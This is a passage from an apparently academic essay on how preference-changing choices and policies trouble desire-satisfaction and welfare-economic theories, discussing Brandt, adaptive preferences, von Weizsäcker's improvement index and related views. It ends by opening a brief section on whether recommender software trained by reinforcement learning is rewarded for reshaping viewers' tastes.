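The table's last column suggests a simpler remedy, which is to hold people's present wants fixed and count only changes to the world. The teenager's score then improves only if she gets the singing career. Zinke thinks a defender of this rule needs to explain why existing preferences should have priority over ones a person could acquire. For illustration, she offers a compromise in which we satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it is not. This would allow the parents to redirect their daughter and would keep most people out of the machine. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the compromise, because the natural reasons for it concern autonomy, or people shaping their own preferences, and the theory counts only the amount of satisfaction.

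A strict ban on changing people's wants would rule out some therapy, but a rule based on all of a person's present wants, including those about themselves, can recommend it. A gambler who goes to a therapist usually wants to stop wanting to gamble. His wants are part of the world, so when the urge disappears, he gets something he wanted. Severe depression is harder for this rule, because a person may have lost the wish to recover along with most other wishes. The wants they had before the illness and those they would have after recovery may both support treatment, but a rule based only on present wants can't count either.

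Grief is also a problem for Zinke's compromise. A widow wants her husband back, which nobody can make happen. If we can't change her wants, we can offer her only company and practical help. Under the compromise, we should change a want that is impossible to satisfy, so if a pill could remove her longing on the day of the funeral, we should give it to her. Antifrustrationism seems to imply the same. Many people would refuse the pill because they see grief as part of loving someone who has died, though few would want to feel it as sharply ten years later.

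So the impossibility of satisfying a want isn't enough to justify changing it. We also need to consider what the widow thinks about her grief, including how she would like it to change. The teenager's view of her ambition matters too. She might prefer to try for a singing career and fail, in which case her parents would need a better reason to distract her than that painting is easier.

Education is the hardest case for a rule against changing wants, because teachers and parents set out to give children interests they don't yet have. Heathwood notes that we work to cultivate tastes and encourage some desires over others in our children, which suggests that many people think some things are more worth wanting than others. A five-year-old may have several wants that favour going outside and none that favour learning to read or play the violin. If only those wants count, much of school is a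 mistake. If the wants a child will acquire count equally, an upbringing that teaches the child to want only what is already available (philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences) may rank as high as a good education, or higher.

Reading helps people get almost anything they might later want, so there is a good case for teaching it that doesn't depend on creating new satisfactions. This defence is less convincing for violin lessons, since a child who never has them may not miss them and may be just as good at getting everything else they want. To explain how lessons could still benefit the child, a desire theorist has to either count the new love of music as a gain or accept that music is worth wanting whether or not the child wants it.

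## Would counting only informed or freely formed preferences help?

A child raised to want only what is already available may become an adult who gets everything he wants. Many desire theorists would exclude some of that adult's wants. Some would exclude any want he would lose if he knew more, and others would consider how he came to have it. In the grid for music and sport, Bykvist assumes that defective wants have already been removed, but he counts a self's preferences as rational as long as they fit together. A more demanding test might remove the disagreement between the musician and the athlete.

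### Brandt's procedure

An idealised preference is one that a person would have with full information and no errors of reasoning. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt set out a procedure for finding such preferences, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a time when they can affect the desire being tested. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

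Suppose a man has hated all dogs, even those he knows to be harmless, since one bit him in childhood. If he often pictured how most dogs behave, his hatred might fade. If it did, Brandt would call it irrational. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt allowed only facts and logic to change the desire. He excluded the prestige of other people, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

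Brandt accepted that nobody can follow the procedure perfectly. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, quotes him admitting that people can't keep every feature of their options equally in mind at once and can only try to come as close as possible.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes the procedure as taking its facts from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. He objects that a person can represent the same facts vividly in more than one way, and may end up with different desires as a result. A smoker could think about lung cancer as a percentage, as a photograph of a tumour or as the story of an uncle's last year. If these affect her differently, there is no single answer to what she would want after facing the facts. This also gives whoever presents the facts power over the answer. A careers adviser could show the young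 person a film of a cup final or an injured player's diary, and both might be accurate.

Sennett mainly objects that Brandt asks only how a desire would respond to the facts, not how it should. Brandt admitted that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them, and by his definition these are rational. Sennett points out that the definition also counts an alcoholic's desire to drink as rational if it persists after he has lost his family, job and friends and knows exactly why. He suggests that we could instead call a desire rational only if the facts would create or strengthen it, irrational if they would weaken it, and non-rational if they would make no difference. That would make the alcoholic's desire non-rational, but probably many ordinary tastes too, and a standard that ignored them would have few preferences left to count.

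Brandt's admission matters a great deal when a choice shapes what people want. Twenty years of training might fix the athlete's love of sport so firmly that no fact could change it, and twenty years of practice might do the same for the musician's love of music. Both would then pass the test despite disagreeing with each other.

### Informed preferences

In 1990, the philosopher Richard Arneson proposed a similar standard for comparing how well off different people are. As Voorhoeve describes it, a person's welfare depends on how far she satisfies her ideally rational preferences about her own life, meaning those she would have if she deliberated for as long as would ideally be needed, calmly, with all the pertinent information and without errors in reasoning. Arneson thought no standard could come closer to the person's own view without counting things she values only by mistake. The standard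 also means the state doesn't have to decide what a good life is. He compared the good to "an empty basket" that each person fills with her own considered evaluations.

In Voorhoeve's example, Paul could become an artist or a banker. Both possible selves have preferences of this kind, and they still disagree. Voorhoeve stipulates this, so the example doesn't prove that they would still disagree after ideal deliberation. But he also describes two food lovers who enjoy exactly the same dishes. One would happily give up her taste for fine dining in return for a taste for music, while the other would not. Neither seems to have missed any fact.

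Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues for using informed preferences, which people can form using accurate information and careful judgement. These preferences can rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent. Ideal preferences, by contrast, require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and he regards the theory based on them as untenable. Critics of that theory argue that a fully informed version of someone might be so different that its wishes would have no bearing on the real person's good, or that the real person might not recognise its authority.

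Fumagalli answers five objections to this standard, including that economists cannot reconstruct informed preferences and that satisfying them is not what makes people well off. None of the five concerns preferences that change with the choice, and the conditions he defends help little with those. One condition is consistency, and Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the circle. But the musician and the athlete each have a consistent ranking, so neither has a circular choice to revise, and the conflict between the two rankings remains.

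Fumagalli uses a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel as an illustration. Under this method, one option is clearly better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Sometimes people's choices vary with features of the situation that don't affect welfare, such as the wording of the options. The method then leaves the ranking open unless a demonstrable mistake explains the variation. Suppose we treat the musician and the athlete as one person choosing in two situations. That person would choose music in one and sport in the other, and neither choice would be a mistake, so the method doesn't rank the two lives. It does rank Ana's options, because both of her possible selves would choose life at home, but she would feel nothing about that life.

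Fumagalli thinks critics exaggerate how often such ambiguities arise, because satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people's own goals better than satisfying confused ones. This is a good reason to disregard the choice of someone who has misread a pension form. But the argument takes the person's goals as given, and the musician and the athlete have different goals.

### Would ideal selves agree?

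Someone might reply that the musician and the athlete disagree only because they are not yet ideal enough. Bykvist thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. Suppose idealising a self means giving it all the relevant facts and correcting its mistakes about how to get what it wants. Its wants will still depend on its character, which the choice of career changes. Anyone who expects the two selves to agree has to show that their agreement would survive even a drastic change of personality. Bykvist doesn't claim to have proved this impossible, but he sees plenty of reasons to doubt it.

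We could guarantee agreement by defining the ideal self as someone who knows all the facts about value and cares only about what is objectively desirable. But then something is good for a person because it is objectively desirable, and the ideal self's wants add nothing to the explanation. Fumagalli mentions Alexander Sarch's similar criticism that the ideal standard becomes unilluminating if full information includes the true theory of welfare. Bykvist adds that such preferences couldn't break ties. If marriage and single life were equally worthwhile, the ideal self would be indifferent between them, so an endorsement theorist couldn't use that self's preference to settle the matter.

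A more promising reply is to tell each self how its attitudes would change. A single man who wants to marry might lose interest if he knew that he would dislike being married. This would work where someone wants a thing only on the condition that they will go on wanting it. Ana's liking for home might be like this, and Bykvist guesses that many people now view marriage this way.

Suppose a self keeps its positive rating of another life only if the self leading that life would favour it too. Otherwise, the rating falls to zero.

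| Choice | Ratings before | Ratings after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage or single life | Married self: −2, 0. Single self: 8, 6 | Married self: −2, 0. Single self: 0, 6 | Both selves prefer single life |
| Ana's home town or abroad | Ana at home: 0, −2. Ana abroad: 8, 6 | Ana at home: 0, −2. Ana abroad: 0, 6 | Each self prefers its own life |
| Music or sport | Musician: 6, 4. Athlete: 3, 9 | No change | Each self prefers its own life |

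The marriage case now has a clear answer. Ana's contradiction also disappears, because Dominance applies only when her two selves share a preference, and they no longer share one for home. But the musician and the athlete disagree as much as before. Each already favours the other's life to some extent, and the person who would lead that life would favour it too, so every rating still counts.

We could go further and suppose that each self defers completely to whoever would lead the life in question. The musician would then rate sport at 9, because the athlete does, and the athlete would rate music at 6. Both rows would then be 6 and 9. On a common scale, this gives the same ranking as the diagonal rule. The two selves would agree, but only because neither had its own view of the other's life. People whose wants were all like this would have no objection to becoming anybody, provided they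 would be pleased with the result.

Most people aren't like this, because they have ideals. Bykvist gives the example of someone whose religion teaches that marriage is sacred whether or not people want it. People don't give up an ideal just because they learn that they will later stop holding it. The honest official who turns down a corrupting post knows that he would be happy in it, and that may be part of what horrifies him.

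A theorist could filter out ideals as irrational, but this would remove much of what people care about. Voorhoeve considers someone who ranks the values she might have only by how easily she could satisfy them. He argues that she couldn't be committed to a cause or a relationship. If ideal deliberation left people in this condition, that would be a reason to doubt that it shows what matters to them.

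### Wants shaped by a lack of options

More information may also not change the preferences of someone who knows exactly how little is open to her and has stopped wanting more. The social theorist Jon Elster examined such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only wants count, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. Elster objected that the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

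Elster reserved the term "adaptive preference" for adjustments that happen without the person's awareness. He contrasted them with character planning, in which someone deliberately sets out to want what he can have. Stoic and Buddhist teachers have recommended forms of this. Elster thought the results tend to differ too. The fox, who doesn't notice his preferences changing, runs down the grapes he can't reach, whereas a character planner may learn to value what he already has more highly.

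We must also distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who moves from the country to a city may come to prefer the city because he now knows what it offers. Elster suggested asking whether his preference would reverse if he moved back. If it would, it is probably just an adaptation to his circumstances, whereas a preference based on experience of both places should last.

This test doesn't help us choose between the musician and the athlete. Their preferences depend on the lives they lead, so if we reject every preference that varies with the life led, we discard both rows and have nothing left to judge by. If we reject only preferences caused by a lack of options, we will probably keep both, because the young person could have entered either career and acquired the tastes through practice. The musician may have talked himself out of sport after it became too late to start, in which case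 his low rating of it is partly sour grapes. Correcting for that would raise the rating, but he could still prefer music.

The most troubling cases involve people who never had much choice. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time, such as landless labourers and dominated housewives, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. A measure of satisfied desire would then make their deprivation look much less serious than it is. In earlier work, Sen cited a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after mass deaths began in the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, whom Sen regarded as particularly deprived. Reports of health are only indirect evidence about preferences, but these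 suggest that people can get used to conditions they would otherwise complain about.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave further examples from India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Some women in Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but did not think their condition was unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala, spent years carrying bricks at a kiln, where men could be promoted to better-paid work and women could not. She seems to have accepted this as the way things were. Better information might be enough to change the preferences of the women in Andhra Pradesh. It is less clear whether it would change Jayamma's, since she could already see every day what the men were doing.

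Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be as well as at what they want. A desire theorist can try to avoid that conclusion by excluding adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that this would exclude too much, because many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up painting and come to love it. It would be cruel and odd to tell her that her success as a painter doesn't count because she would never have started if she could still run. Bruckner proposed to separate the good cases from the bad by asking whether the person herself endorses the preference.

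This handles the painter well. It also respects what people say about their own lives, which a blanket rule against adaptation does not. But endorsement can adapt too. A woman who has always lived under her husband's authority may approve of her own obedience, and approve of approving of it. Endorsement also changes with the choice between careers: the musician endorses a love of music and the athlete a love of sport, so we would again have to decide whose endorsement counts.

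Dale Dorsey went further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argued that when an adaptive preference seems to matter less than preferences usually do, its being adaptive is not the reason. The claim is more plausible if we compare two women who live simply, own almost nothing and want nothing more. One grew up in poverty and the other gave up a fortune to enter a convent. If they are equally well informed and equally wholehearted, it is not obvious why the same life should be good for the nun and bad for the poor woman. The poor woman's situation may still be very wrong, because nobody offered her anything else. But the wrong could lie in how others have treated her, without her preferences being a poor guide to what is good for her.

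Dorsey's claim seems right about these two women, but real cases are rarely so simple. A poor woman who says she wants nothing more may also be hungry and in pain, and may want the hunger and pain to stop even though she doesn't think they could. The theory can already count that desire, so we don't need to ask where her other desires came from.

If we exclude a preference, we also have to decide what to use in its place. Voorhoeve allows that coercion, oppression, damage to a person's ability to think or an unduly limiting environment might discredit the preferences that result. He thinks we might then have reason to go by the preferences the person had before. This is reasonable for someone who joined a cult at thirty, but someone whose options have been limited since birth has no earlier preferences to return to. We could ask what she would want if she had grown up with more options, but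 she could have done so in many ways, each of which would have given her a different character.

### When the maximiser makes the change

Sour grapes and poverty change people's wants without anyone intending it. Someone who maximises preference satisfaction has a reason to change wants on purpose, and to choose methods that the filters allow. The table covers four such changes and whether the resulting wants would count.

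| Change | Brandt's test | Excluding unconscious adaptation to limited options | Requiring the person's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser lies about life as an athlete | No, if the want would fade once the truth came out | Yes | Only if the endorsement survives |
| A coach trains a child so early and so thoroughly that no fact could shift the want | Yes | Yes, if other careers stay open | Yes, if the training produces endorsement too |
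| Someone knowingly accepts Parfit's addictive drug | Yes, if the craving resists the facts | Yes | No, if the addict wishes the craving would stop |
| Someone knowingly enters the desire machine | Yes, if the new wants resist the facts | Yes | Yes |

Under Brandt's test, the adviser gains nothing by lying if the want would disappear once the person learned the truth. But wants that the coach instils by conditioning count in full, and the more thorough the conditioning is, the more securely they pass. Brandt kept rewards, punishments and prestige out of his procedure for testing desires, but a desire that someone instilled by those means can still survive it. A maximiser who knew this would condition people from a young age instead of deceiving them.

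Arneson's version is stricter about the drug, because an addict who deliberated calmly might well prefer to be free of the craving, and that preference would count. But it is no stricter about the desire machine, which can also give its user a considered preference to be just as he is.

Elster's contrast has a different weakness. Someone who enters the machine after careful thought, in order to want everything he has, is planning his character. So is someone who trains himself to want only what is cheap and nearby. Neither deceives himself as the fox does. If character planning is acceptable whenever it is deliberate, then making one's wants easier to satisfy counts as making one's life better, which the fourth test rules out.

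Counting only the preferences that people endorse having rules out the drug, at least for an addict who hates being addicted. But as with Zinke's proposal to start at the top of the hierarchy, a maximiser could first change what people endorse. The employer whose pill makes staff prefer their jobs would only need to add an ingredient that made them approve of having taken it.

A stricter filter could exclude preferences that were changed in an unacceptable way. It would have to exclude the effects of the employer's pill while allowing those of violin lessons and treatment for depression. The kind of cause doesn't distinguish these cases, because an antidepressant is also a pill and a violin teacher also uses praise. Requiring the person's agreement beforehand would allow most therapy, but a five-year-old can't meaningfully agree to an education. And if agreement beforehand settles the matter,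 the person's earlier preferences have authority over the later ones, although the filter was supposed to avoid choosing between them. Requiring the person's approval afterwards would again allow a pill that produces that approval.

Voorhoeve's phrase "unduly limiting" suggests another possibility, that people form their preferences acceptably when they have enough worthwhile options. But every upbringing limits people somehow. A child in a landlocked village is unlikely to become a sailor, and few people would discount her love of farming for that reason. To call a limit undue, we need a view about which options people ought to have. That view can't come from the preferences we are testing alone, since someone who has adapted to a narrow life may see nothing undue about it.

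So a filter on origins needs a standard of acceptable change that is set before we count any preferences. The standard could be a short list of moral rules against deceiving, drugging or threatening people, rather than a complete theory of the good life, and a maximiser could accept such rules as limits on how to raise satisfaction. They would forbid the employer to hand out the pill, but they wouldn't settle how well off the staff are once they have taken it. If we count their new preferences, their dull and badly paid jobs are excellent for them. If we don't, a man who loves his work and would be miserable without it gains nothing from having it.

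## How can a policy that changes tastes be judged?

Governments build roads, run schools and set taxes, and any of these can change what people want. Economists usually judge such policies by how well they satisfy the preferences of the people affected. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, calls this normative individualism, because the standard comes from individuals and not from anyone else's opinion of which goods are worth having. But if a policy changes people's tastes, the standard for judging it depends on the policy itself. He thinks economists have clung to the assumption of fixed tastes because they saw no other way to keep normative individualism.

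### A city for cars or for bicycles

In an invented example, a town of 100 adults has streets designed for cars, and the council could rebuild them for cycling. An economist would measure each resident's gain or loss in money. The change passes a compensation test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. The example assumes that residents come to prefer whichever streets they live with, and it ignores the cost of building.

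| Tastes used | Value of cycling streets to those who prefer them | Value of car streets to those who prefer them | Better layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed by car streets | 30 people × €600 = €18,000 a year | 70 people × €500 = €35,000 a year | Cars, by €17,000 |
| Formed by cycling streets | 80 people × €400 = €32,000 a year | 20 people × €700 = €14,000 a year | Cycling, by €18,000 |

The plan fails the test before the council rebuilds. If the council rebuilds anyway and someone proposes ten years later to bring the cars back, that proposal fails too.

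Economists have long known that a compensation test can give contradictory results even when tastes are fixed, because a change that makes some people richer also changes how much they can pay. In the example, each resident would, by assumption, pay as much to get a layout as they would accept to give it up, so the reversal comes only from the change in tastes.

Changing tastes also affect what a policy seems to cost. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, point out that the cost of cutting carbon emissions includes the consumption people give up, whose value depends on how much they wanted it. Suppose a driver could save a tonne of carbon dioxide a year by cycling to work. While she loves driving, she would need €200 to make up for the change, so she wouldn't switch to avoid a carbon tax of €80 a tonne. After some years in a cycling city she might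 need only €50, and the same tax would be enough. A model with fixed tastes would miss this fall in cost. But the fall is a saving only if we value her lost driving by the tastes the policy gave her.

### Evidence that tastes change

Some of the best evidence that policy can change tastes comes from the division of Germany, which Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln treated as a natural experiment in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007). From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system with extensive redistribution, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In household surveys from 1997 and 2002, East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did for people who were unemployed, ill or old, even after allowing for differences in economic circumstances. The effect was stronger among older people, who had spent longer under communism. The two populations were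 converging, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

The age pattern is hard to explain unless the system itself affected people. But the survey asked about policies, which people may want only as a means to something else. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine how well someone does in life. A person who believes this could favour more redistribution without caring more about equality.

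Travel habits are closer to the example of the town. Mattauch and Hepburn cite research by Weinberger and Goetzke on people who moved from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars. These people tended to own fewer cars, apparently because they kept their old habits. However, some may have chosen the first city because they never liked driving. Mattauch and Hepburn also say the research does not settle whether people acquire such tastes from the streets or from their neighbours.

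*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) describes a real case that resembles the invented one. In 2007, Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing the city centre to cars. Many residents objected, but approval was high once the zone existed. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have learned that the shops they expected to close stayed open. If they only learned something, the council could go by their later, better-informed judgement. According to the article, this explanation can't be ruled out, but new information is unlikely to explain every response to a change on this scale.

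### Improvement by steps

Von Weizsäcker proposes asking whether people could get from one city to the other by steps they approve of, rather than comparing the two cities directly. They judge each step by the tastes they have at the time, and their tastes adapt before the next step. He assumes people would prefer such a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know it will change what they want.

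A version of his example with two goods shows how this works. Suppose a city has 20 km of cycle lanes and 80 km of main roads, and its residents care more about whichever they are used to having more of. Under a simple formula for such tastes, people used to *a* km of lanes and *b* km of roads approve a change to *x* km and *y* km when

*a*/*x* + *b*/*y* < 2.

If nothing changes, the sum is exactly 2.

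| Proposed change (lanes, roads) | Sum | Do residents approve? |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 80) to (60, 45) | 0.33 + 1.78 = 2.11 | No |
| (20, 80) to (36, 60) | 0.56 + 1.33 = 1.89 | Yes |
| (36, 60) to (60, 45) | 0.60 + 1.33 = 1.93 | Yes |
| (60, 45) to (20, 80) | 3.00 + 0.56 = 3.56 | No |

Residents would refuse to go from 20 km of lanes to 60 km at once, but they would accept 36 km and, once they were used to that, 60 km. No series of approved steps leads back. For any approved change, *a*/*x* and *b*/*y* add up to less than 2. Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 have a product less than 1, so *xy* is greater than *ab*. The product of the two lengths therefore rises with every step, here from 1,600 to 2,160 to 2,700. This gives a fixed index of improvement even though the residents' tastes keep changing.

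Von Weizsäcker proved in 1971 that such an index exists for two goods under certain conditions. According to his *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), many theorists believed that the result could not extend to more goods, and no economic theorist followed it up. The 2005 paper extends it, but assumes that approved steps never run in a circle. The 2013 paper tries to derive this assumption from the way tastes change.

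### When approved steps run in a circle

Albert and Hahnel begin a chapter on changing preferences in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* with a childhood daydream in which a walker can get from any point to any other without going uphill, because the landscape changes along the way. Someone whose tastes changed like this could approve of every step and still end up back where they started.

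Von Weizsäcker thinks people's tastes are usually too conservative for this. He calls preferences adaptive if anyone who prefers *y* while used to *x* would still prefer *y* to *x* after getting used to *y*. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris would still rather live in Paris after moving there. This sense of "adaptive" is wider than Elster's, which covers only unconscious adjustment to a lack of options. Von Weizsäcker's definition excludes Bykvist's marriage case, where the person could marry and divorce for ever and each change would look like an improvement.

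But the condition doesn't prevent longer circles. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with the same rankings as in the example of the city, the coast and the mountains, where every move round the circle satisfies the condition. The person in the city, for instance, prefers the mountains and would still prefer them to the city after moving.

To rule such cases out, he adds three assumptions about preferences over bundles of goods:

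- **Continuity.** If someone prefers one bundle to another, slight changes in the bundles or in their tastes won't reverse this.
- **Non-satiation.** People always prefer a bundle that has more of every good.
- **Regularity.** For any bundle of two goods, we can draw a curve through all the bundles that a person likes equally well. The curves for two different sets of tastes either coincide or meet only at the bundle we started with.

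When there are more than two goods, he also assumes that if a person can improve from *x* to *z* through some other bundle, they can do so through a mixture of *x* and *z*. Under these assumptions, a series of approved steps cannot return to its starting point if preferences are adaptive.

The assumptions suit choices about kilometres of road better than choices between whole lives, because people can't go from single to married in small steps, and the person in the mountains can't try a life that is one-tenth coastal. Von Weizsäcker notes that even for ordinary goods, his theorem doesn't simply carry over to quantities that come only in whole units.

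He also gives a much shorter proof for cases in which we can compare how strongly different selves feel. Suppose no self rates a life higher than the self who leads it does, so that the highest number in each column of the attitude grid is on the diagonal. When a person makes an approved move, their current self rates the new life above the old one, and getting used to the new life cannot lower that rating. The person's rating of their current life therefore rises with every approved move, so they never return to the start. The circle of three lives breaks this assumption, because the self on the coast rates the city at 3 but the self in the city rates it at 2. Where the assumption holds, every approved move is also an improvement under Bykvist's diagonal rule.

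### Does a path of approval show that people are better off?

In von Weizsäcker's theory, the index also explains what people buy once they have had time to adapt. Suppose someone with the tastes in the road example cycles as much as they drive, and the price of cycling then falls to a quarter of what it was. They would soon cycle twice as much as they drive, and four times as much once their habits had adapted. Robert Pollak, an economist who studied habit formation in the 1970s, denied that an index derived from long-run purchases measures welfare. Such an index may predict what people will end up buying without showing that this is better for them.

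Von Weizsäcker's answer depends on his assumption that people prefer a series of improvements to standing still. This is plausible if they know only that their tastes will change, but less so if they know how the series will end. The honest official might do a contractor one small favour, and each further favour might seem acceptable after the last. If he could foresee that the favours would end in corruption, he would have a good reason not to begin.

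In the early 1970s, Herbert Gintis made a broader complaint about welfare economics, arguing that an economy shapes people's tastes and abilities, partly through work and schooling. People with little chance of satisfying work or a close community may come to care more about the consumer goods a market can give them. If so, we can't defend the market just by showing that it supplies what they have come to want. Counting only the steps they approve of wouldn't help either, since their tastes at the first step would already reflect the system being judged.

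People's preference for what they already have can also keep them from something better. Von Weizsäcker suggests health care funding in Britain, Germany and Switzerland as an example. Each population strongly prefers its own system, but he conjectures that two of the three countries could improve by switching to another. In such cases, there may be a series of changes that people would approve at each step, but that costs more at first than they can afford. They would have to borrow to pay for changes whose benefits they can't yet appreciate.

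Von Weizsäcker therefore welcomes entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against but later want. This changes the standard, because his index counts steps that people approve of before their tastes adapt, and people approve of these products only afterwards. The employer whose pill makes staff love a dull job gets approval in the same way. The index is better at withholding credit for changed tastes, because the staff would have to approve of the job before taking the pill.

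### Rules and deeper preferences

The economist Viktor Vanberg proposes judging rules instead of outcomes. On his approach, we should ask which rules people would agree to live under, and accept the results of the choices they make under those rules. The council would need a procedure that residents would accept for making decisions about streets, such as a vote after a five-year trial. It wouldn't have to decide whether drivers' or cyclists' tastes are the right standard.

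People can often agree on a procedure without knowing what they will want later, which helps when tastes will change. But the choice of procedure can matter as much as the choice of streets. In the town, a vote before building would favour cars by 70 to 30, and a vote after the trial would favour cycling by 80 to 20. Residents who foresaw this would argue about when to hold the vote. Preferences about rules can also adapt, as the German survey suggests. If people raised under different rules each endorse their own, agreement no longer gives us a standard independent of the system we want to judge.

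Mattauch and Hepburn look for a standard more stable than tastes in transport. They imagine a planner choosing between a district built around electric cars and one built around walking, cycling and public transport. Both run on renewable energy, so the planner can't choose by comparing emissions. She could ask people which tastes they would like to have, but many have no view or don't realise that streets will affect their tastes. She also can't ask residents who haven't been born.

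She could instead rely on deeper preferences, such as those for comfort, reliability and privacy. Driving would then be one way of getting these things, and the taste for it could change without changing the standard. Mattauch and Hepburn find this attractive but doubt that it would settle the details. One district might offer more privacy and the other cleaner air, and people would still have to decide how much each was worth. Even deep preferences, such as willingness to take risks, might change over several generations.

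Mattauch and Hepburn also consider judging the districts by how happy people would be. Changes in taste would then affect the planner's forecast but not her standard. They conclude that a substantive standard such as happiness, or perhaps one based on deeper preferences, would guide policy better than the preferences people reveal in their choices. A happiness standard would pass the test of independence, but it would no longer let people decide for themselves what matters in their lives.

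### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson give preferences a large role but do not equate welfare with satisfying them. On their evidential view, what people prefer is good evidence of what benefits them if they are thinking about their own welfare, know the relevant facts and judge well. When two preferences conflict, we can look for further evidence, as we would if two witnesses disagreed.

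*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* develops this view for large policies. Some philosophers have a method for small ones. Suppose Simon takes cake at his office cafeteria but regrets it when he is training for a marathon. We can ask whether a preference for cake or for fruit fits better with his other attitudes, and fruit fits better with his ambition to run well. This method works because moving the cake won't change his ambitions. Closing a city centre to cars might change how much residents enjoy being outdoors and how much they mind a slower journey, so their other attitudes may not give us a fixed standard either.

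The article suggests treating a person's different valuations as a range. Suppose an energy-saving appliance has an equal chance of gaining its owner €1,500 or losing €1,000. If the appliance is a departure from what the owner is used to, losses count twice as much as gains, so its value is 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = −€250. If a law makes such appliances standard, losses and gains count equally, and its value becomes 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = €250. The owner's preferences therefore don't settle whether the law is good for the owner. Under this proposal, policymakers could use other evidence about welfare to decide, such as a trial comparing people with and without the appliance, but only within the range from −€250 to €250. Outside that range, they would be relying on a valuation that the owner doesn't hold in any relevant situation.

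Rebuilding the streets would be worth between −€17,000 and €18,000 a year to the town, and this range doesn't depend on which streets the council builds. Data on injuries, air quality and travel times could help the council choose a figure within it.

But a range can represent either one person's vague preference or a disagreement between definite ones. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that people's attitudes are often fuzzy although economists model them as precise. That seems right about someone who can't say exactly what a quiet street is worth, but the driver and the cyclist may each have a definite preference and disagree. The article calls its proposal a reframing and defends it partly because the result is useful for welfare analysis. A reader who thinks we owe something to the driver's present wishes won't find them any less definite because she would have different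 ones later.

The range also gives policymakers a reason to create new preferences. If the employer's pill makes a worker value a dull job at €60,000 a year instead of €20,000, the top of the range rises by €40,000. The article excludes valuations that there is good reason to distrust, such as those based on false beliefs, but the worker may know everything about the job and the pill. Excluding the new valuation would again require a standard for acceptable changes of preference. Other evidence might show that the worker was no better off, but then we would need to know what it was evidence of. Desire theorists would say it was evidence about which of the worker's wants are satisfied, so they would still have to choose between the old wants and the new.

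### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

The economist Robert Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they may want, instead of trying to find out which preferences show what is good for them. Someone who changes their mind about cycling still benefits from having been able to choose, whether or not their choices form a consistent pattern. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden criticises economists who correct people's choices for supposed mistakes. He thinks they assume that each person has an "inner rational agent", with consistent preferences that psychological biases distort, and that psychology does not support this assumption.

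This avoids much of the problem with changing tastes. A new want doesn't create a new opportunity, so an employer gets no credit for handing out the pill. A range of options also stays the same size whichever one a person ends up liking.

Sugden's criticism of other economists doesn't establish his own proposal. We could give up looking for an inner rational agent and still treat people's views about their lives as evidence of their welfare. *Preferences versus opportunities* groups this evidential view with theories on which welfare consists in satisfied preferences, because both try to justify economists' practice of inferring well-being from preferences. It defends that practice against Sugden's alternative and argues that opportunities would not be a more reliable or informative foundation for welfare economics.

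In the town example, comparing residents' opportunities may not show which policy is better. If the council added a night bus without taking anything away, residents would clearly have more opportunity. But suppose the streets have room for only one layout. With car streets, residents can drive across town in ten minutes, and with cycling streets, they can let their children ride to school alone. Neither set of opportunities contains the other, so to compare them we have to decide how much each opportunity matters. Residents will answer that question differently before and after the streets change.

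Also, not everyone wants more options. Someone trying to quit smoking may be glad if the nearest shop stops selling cigarettes, although they then have less opportunity. If a shop began to sell Parfit's addictive drug, that would count as an extra opportunity even for people who wished they could never buy it.

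## Is a machine that learns preferences rewarded for changing them?

A video site can change a viewer's tastes a little each time it picks the next clip, whereas the council in the cycling example could change tastes only by rebuilding the streets. The site also records how the viewer responds. If engineers adjust the software to get better responses, changing the viewer's tastes may be one way to get them.

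### Learning from clicks and ratings

Suppose a video site gives its software one point whenever a viewer clicks on a recommended clip. At first the software picks clips roughly at random. In reinforcement learning, a training program then adjusts the software repeatedly so that choices leading to more points become more common. The points are the reward, and the software's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. The horizon is the number of steps over which the points add up. Only the next click matters with a horizon of one, but with a horizon of 100, a clip may be worth showing because of the clicks it leads to much later.

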